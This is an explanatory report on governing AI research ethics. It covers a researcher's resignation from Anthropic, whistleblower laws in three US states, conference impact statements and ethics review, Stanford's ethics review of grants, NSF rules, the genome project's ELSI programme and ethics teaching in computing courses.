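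Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was different because he did not work on safety. He helped build the models as a pretraining researcher, and he left the industry altogether. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

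Some reports overstated what he had witnessed. The headline on Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at Anthropic, but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive unlikely, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

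In response to the resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". A senior employee could evidently say this in public and keep his job, at least for the time being. That counts in the company's favour, though open speech had not by itself produced the plan he thought was missing.

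Coxon had earlier signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July appeal to the American government for ways to pace AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July and later 1,171.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 | Share of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

About 11% of Anthropic's employees and 7% of OpenAI's had signed, assuming Anthropic had roughly 4,750 people that summer and OpenAI still had the 4,500 reported in March. The signatories include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. Almost a quarter withheld their names from the public list, which suggests that some of them expected to face negative consequences for signing.

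Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed the statement, and it asks nothing of their companies, so it should not be treated as a revolt. Unlike the Project Maven petition, *Pacing the Frontier* asks a government to help build tools that do not yet exist. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, noted the gap in his comment and wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. The statement is good evidence that concern about the pace of research extends well beyond safety teams, but it is a weak check on any one employer because no employer can be said to have refused it.

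### What the law protects

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies for an anonymous way to report risks and a promise not to retaliate.

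California wrote part of this into law with Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have laws that take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the newer duties.

| State | Protection for staff | What companies must disclose |
|---|---|---|
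| California | Bans retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic danger or breaches of the act; large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel | A safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York | General labour law covers reports of illegal acts or a specific danger to public health or safety | A safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
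| Illinois | General whistleblower law offers similar cover | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, among other duties |

Under California's channel, a large developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its response, and must pass reports to its directors every quarter. A manager can therefore no longer suppress a warning simply by not answering it. The act also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework, so a safety employee who sees that happen can now report a breach of law rather than only a broken promise. This rule does not cover pledges that the company leaves out of its framework, which might include a promised share of compute.

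The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports made to the authorities or inside the company. Coxon trained models and posted his warning on social media, so it probably would not have covered him on either count. A ban on retaliation also does not replace the unvested shares that employees lose if they choose to resign.

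Ethics staff gain least from California's act, which defines catastrophic risk by events such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A social scientist who found that a company's hiring tool rejected qualified women would have to rely on general employment and discrimination law. None of the three states' AI laws would give a researcher in Gebru's position, whose managers want a paper withdrawn, the right to publish it.

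## Ethics requirements in universities, conferences and research funding

University researchers depend on funders to pay for their projects and on conferences to publish the results, so both can require them to consider harm first. Universities can also teach students to do this before their careers begin. These measures reach many thousands of people who work outside frontier companies, though most of the measures take up only a few hours of a project.

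### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began to require a broader impact statement in every paper, describing the good and bad effects the work might have on society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. The penalty for a poor statement was unclear. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

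*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted NeurIPS papers. The median length was 138 words. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", while the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words long and covered misuse, fairness, energy use and other topics. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed for very theoretical work. The share was 25% among theory papers and 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

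Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The measure is crude because an author can promise better hospital care without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and also found that some authors listed only benefits. Of the 300 statements, 24% mentioned bias, 19% privacy and 6% effects on labour.

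Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which most authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. Authors usually wrote it after finishing their experiments, so even a thoughtful author could change little except the text. Some authors valued the exercise, and 16% of those surveyed had sought outside help. Ashurst and colleagues think one year with little guidance for authors is too short a trial to show what such statements could achieve.

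NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. Authors instead filled in a checklist, with a question about whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for more results. The NeurIPS (2026) paper template still includes the checklist, and under NeurIPS's checklist guidelines the conference rejects papers without one before review, though authors can comply without answering carefully. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language processing, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 version.

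### What happens to papers that reviewers flag

Conferences also send papers with possible ethical problems to a second group of reviewers. Under the rules NeurIPS (2026) published in May, ordinary reviewers flag a paper, and volunteer ethics reviewers then describe the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The programme committee alone accepts or rejects papers, and it does not have to follow this advice. It can reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics, but rarely does. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted several others, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026).

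Nishi and colleagues' own study is the best evidence on whether ethics flags change research. It covers ICLR, the only one of the three leading machine-learning conferences that publishes all its submissions and reviews. They found 2,498 flagged papers between 2022 and 2026, and the annual number rose from 107 to 1,100. Of these papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these, checked the likely matches by hand and compared 446 pairs of submitted and later versions.

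| What changed in response to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last row included removing personal identifiers, asking participants for consent and adding safety tests. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. In most of the 25 review histories that the team read in full, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new panel at the next conference could easily miss it. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a "coin flip".

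The 17% may understate the effect of flags. The study leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, which ICLR presumably accepted and whose authors had the most reason to satisfy reviewers. It also misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. The team could not confirm a later version of 1,411 papers, and if 5% of those projects ended because of a flag, about 70 more would belong in the last row. However, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, and some flags are mistaken.

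Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the problem remains. This would take little work and would remove authors' main reason to drop a promise. They also suggest an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data, but this would take far more reviewers. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to handle up to five papers. At that rate, ICLR's 1,100 flagged papers in 2026 would need at least 220 reviewers for each paper to get one review.

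### Stanford's condition on grants

A funder can intervene earlier than a conference, before researchers have collected data or built anything. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review does this by making grant money conditional on an ethics review. It fills a gap left by institutional review boards, the committees that protect people who take part in studies. According to *Ethics & Society Review*, American federal rules direct those boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A team that trains a surveillance model on existing data may therefore need no ethical approval.

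The review has five steps:

1. Applicants attach a short statement of the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how the project's design will reduce them.
2. The funder selects the proposals it wants to support on merit.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each selected proposal, score their level of concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
4. The panel asks for a response from the teams whose projects worry it most, and continues the exchange if the answer is inadequate.
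5. The panel sends its recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to Stanford's AI institute (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). It asked for a further response from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the small proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

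One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would concentrate on the students most likely to stay and neglect groups with high drop-out rates. The researchers promised to test the tutors with diverse groups of students and to design them for classrooms with a teacher present. The panel was more easily satisfied about a sensor that measures stress at work, accepting a promise to explain its privacy features in every paper. That promise would do little to stop an employer from misusing the technology.

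Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), the published version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. In interviews with 16 grantees, four could identify a specific change, and one had rethought the project's main question to put privacy first.

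This is good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review, but weaker evidence that it changes what they do. The people who designed the review also published the evaluation, although outside researchers conducted the interviews. The evaluation had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review. Nobody seems to have compared the finished projects with what the researchers promised, as Nishi and colleagues did with ICLR papers.

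Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Bias was a risk in 80% of the AI institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team realised while writing its statement that a tool for predicting whether chemicals are toxic could help someone design poisons. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* (2026), a call for about 25 grants of up to $75,000, still requires a one-page statement. Stanford University (2023) reported that several large technology companies were using the review as a model.

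Stanford's ethics statement requirement could still become a formality. Some early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing the risk. One grantee warned that more guidance could turn the statements into templates, and a language model can now produce a plausible page in seconds. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* has a lighter requirement of one to three paragraphs.

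Follow-up is probably the weakest part of Stanford's review. The organisers originally planned to revisit each team's commitments in its annual grant report. The 2026 seed grants require a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call doesn't mention the safeguards teams promised. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that approval in advance has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers and that reviewers should also look back at what happened. Someone could check all 25 of Stanford's seed projects in a few weeks.

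### National funders' rules

In 2022 the US National Academies recommended similar conditions for computing research across the country, though the recommendations are not binding. *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* advised funders to require applicants to address ethical and social questions, to assess the answers, and to ask about them again in project reports. It also recommended that universities give computer scientists access to colleagues in ethics and the social sciences, and that conferences and journals consider ethical and social questions in peer review.

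Congress turned part of this approach into law the same year. Under the U.S. Code, NSF had until August 2024 to make ethical and societal considerations part of grant proposals wherever they apply. The requirement is easy to avoid, because applicants may simply state that they can foresee no ethical or societal risks, and NSF's director decides how much the answers affect an award.

NSF was still collecting opinions on how to carry out the law in November 2024, according to Social Science Space. In July 2026, NSF proposed a complete revision of its grant rules. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists changes to research security, public access to papers and NSF's powers to end a grant. It does not list a duty to discuss risks to society, but it covers only some of the changes. The public could comment until 24 August, according to *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial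 Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026).

NSF has moved faster on other rules. It has implemented a section of the same law that restricts grants to universities with Confucius Institutes, which have ties to the Chinese government. For awards from 8 December 2025, its definition of research misconduct also covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools, as Old Dominion University told its researchers. The misconduct rule protects the honesty of research but does not address whether an honest project could harm the public.

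The NSF's history shows how a requirement can become less effective. Since 1997 it has judged proposals partly on their "broader impacts". In *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”* (2023), David Guston recounts that Congress redefined the criterion in 2010 after general disappointment with it. He cites the philosopher Adam Briggle's complaint that it treats every impact as a benefit, although innovation also produces losers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) similarly argues that several funders give applicants little reason to mention harms because their criteria refer only to public benefit and the needs of society.

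The European Union has a more systematic procedure. Under its Horizon 2020 programme, applicants completed an ethics self-assessment, at least two outside experts screened the proposals that raised concerns, and serious or complex cases received a fuller assessment. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes this as a routine step for every proposal in line for funding. The current programme, Horizon Europe, keeps this procedure and adds questions about AI. The EU can write conditions into the grant agreement, so researchers who ignore them risk losing money, while Stanford's panel depends on the funder for that power.

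### The genome project's reserved share

Impact statements and grant reviews mostly ask technical researchers to consider ethics for a few hours, but the Human Genome Project paid specialists to study ethics as their main work. In 1988, at the press conference on his appointment to lead the American project, the biologist James Watson announced that it would fund research on its own social consequences. He set the share at 3% of the budget and raised it to 5% in 1991, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* notes that Congress made 5% the legal minimum.

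The ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications) programme made the US National Institutes of Health the world's largest public funder of bioethics, according to *Adapt or perish?*. Its early priorities were the private and fair use of genetic information, the introduction of genetic tests into medicine, the conduct of genetics research, and education.

The ELSI program's clearest product was a new research field whose members regularly worked with geneticists on large projects. Its influence on policy is harder to establish. Work it funded on genetic discrimination contributed to a 2008 American law that bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but patient groups also campaigned for the law, and Congress took more than a decade to pass it.

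Critics have long suspected that Watson wanted the programme to be harmless. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* repeats a remark attributed to him, that he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises a more substantial objection from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thought the programme spent too much effort on the later social effects of genetics and too little on steering the science, and that it could not be truly independent inside the project it studied. Some bioethicists also feared that the money would draw scholars away from other urgent problems in medicine.

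*We have never been ELSI researchers* defends paying social scientists from the science budget as a responsible way to fund research. The programme met its official goals of understanding the issues and developing policy options. Watson's remark is evidence of his motives but not of what several hundred researchers later achieved. Kitcher's objection is harder to answer, because nobody in the programme had the authority to change the genome project's plans.

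Other fields have copied the idea, including nanotechnology in the United States and genomics in Europe. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes reserving 5% of geoengineering research budgets for ELSI work, but through independent projects. In *An ELSI for AI* (2025), Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, uses the genome programme as a model for AI. Her starting point is more modest than that of Bengio and co-authors, who propose reserving a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use.

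Even 5% of the estimated $13.9 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025 would be about $695 million, nearly seven times the yearly average that the Humanity AI foundations have pledged. But the genome project had a public budget that Congress could divide, while companies pay for most frontier AI research. Congress could fairly easily set aside part of NSF's AI grants for ethics research, but it would need a levy to raise money from the companies. Preferably, an independent body would distribute that money so that ethics researchers did not depend on the companies they study.

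### Teaching ethics in computing courses

Universities can also teach students about ethics before they deal with funders or conferences. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, philosophers teach sessions within ordinary computer science courses, covering ethical problems related to the technical material. Northeastern University has run similar modules since 2019. The approach suits crowded degrees because it needs no separate course, but it depends on lecturers continuing to give up class time.

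In the pilot survey in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), more than 80% of students in every course found the ethics session interesting, and in all but two classes more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later courses. Northeastern's study, *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), reported that students' moral attitudes improved and that they felt better prepared, but described itself as "merely an early step" towards showing that the method works. For *This Applies to the Real World* (2023), Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler asked focus groups to review a programming assignment with an ethical problem built in, then worked with the groups to develop more assignments based on the technology controversies that affected participants most.

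None of this shows that graduates behave differently at work. The best evidence that ethics teaching can change conduct comes from outside computing. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,143 students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then examined receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who discussed eating meat and stayed at 52% among those who discussed charitable giving. A single class can evidently change a minor personal choice, at least for a while, but an engineer who objects to a profitable product takes a much bigger risk.

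McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) found that showing software students and professional developers the profession's code of ethics beforehand made no detectable difference to their answers to a series of hypothetical dilemmas. Practical exercises may work better. In one at the University of Washington, students review published machine-learning papers from which the teachers have removed all discussion of ethics. The exercise also trains the ethics reviewers that conferences need.

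### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Cost | Reach | Power to stop a project | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statement or checklist | Up to a few hours per paper | Every paper at the conference | Almost none | Good on what authors wrote, poor on effects |
| Ethics review of flagged papers | Volunteers' time | Roughly 5% of submissions at ICLR | Can block publication at one conference, but rarely does | Good for resubmitted papers, poor for accepted or abandoned ones |
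| Stanford's grant review | A page from applicants and at least two reviewers per proposal | Over 160 proposals by late 2024 | Can delay money; the funder decides | One small evaluation without a comparison group |
| Reserved research money | 3–5% of the programme's budget | Specialists in the funded field | None | Histories that disagree about its influence |
| Embedded teaching | Class time and teachers' salaries | Every student on the course | None | Student surveys, with no follow-up at work |

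Ethics review at the grant stage has the best combination of timing and pressure, because researchers want the money and can still change their plans. A national funder could test its effect by randomly selecting half of its AI proposals for ethics review and comparing the finished projects two years later. The test would cost little compared with the grants and would provide stronger evidence than another survey of participants. Grant review would not reach frontier companies, which pay for their own research and can avoid conference review by not publishing.

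Only funding reserved for ethics research creates many jobs in it, so a funder that wants more people to specialise in ethics will have to pay their salaries. ICLR and ICML accepted 11,979 papers in 2026. Two hours on an impact statement for each would have added up to about 13 people working full-time for a year, but spread across people whose main work is something else.
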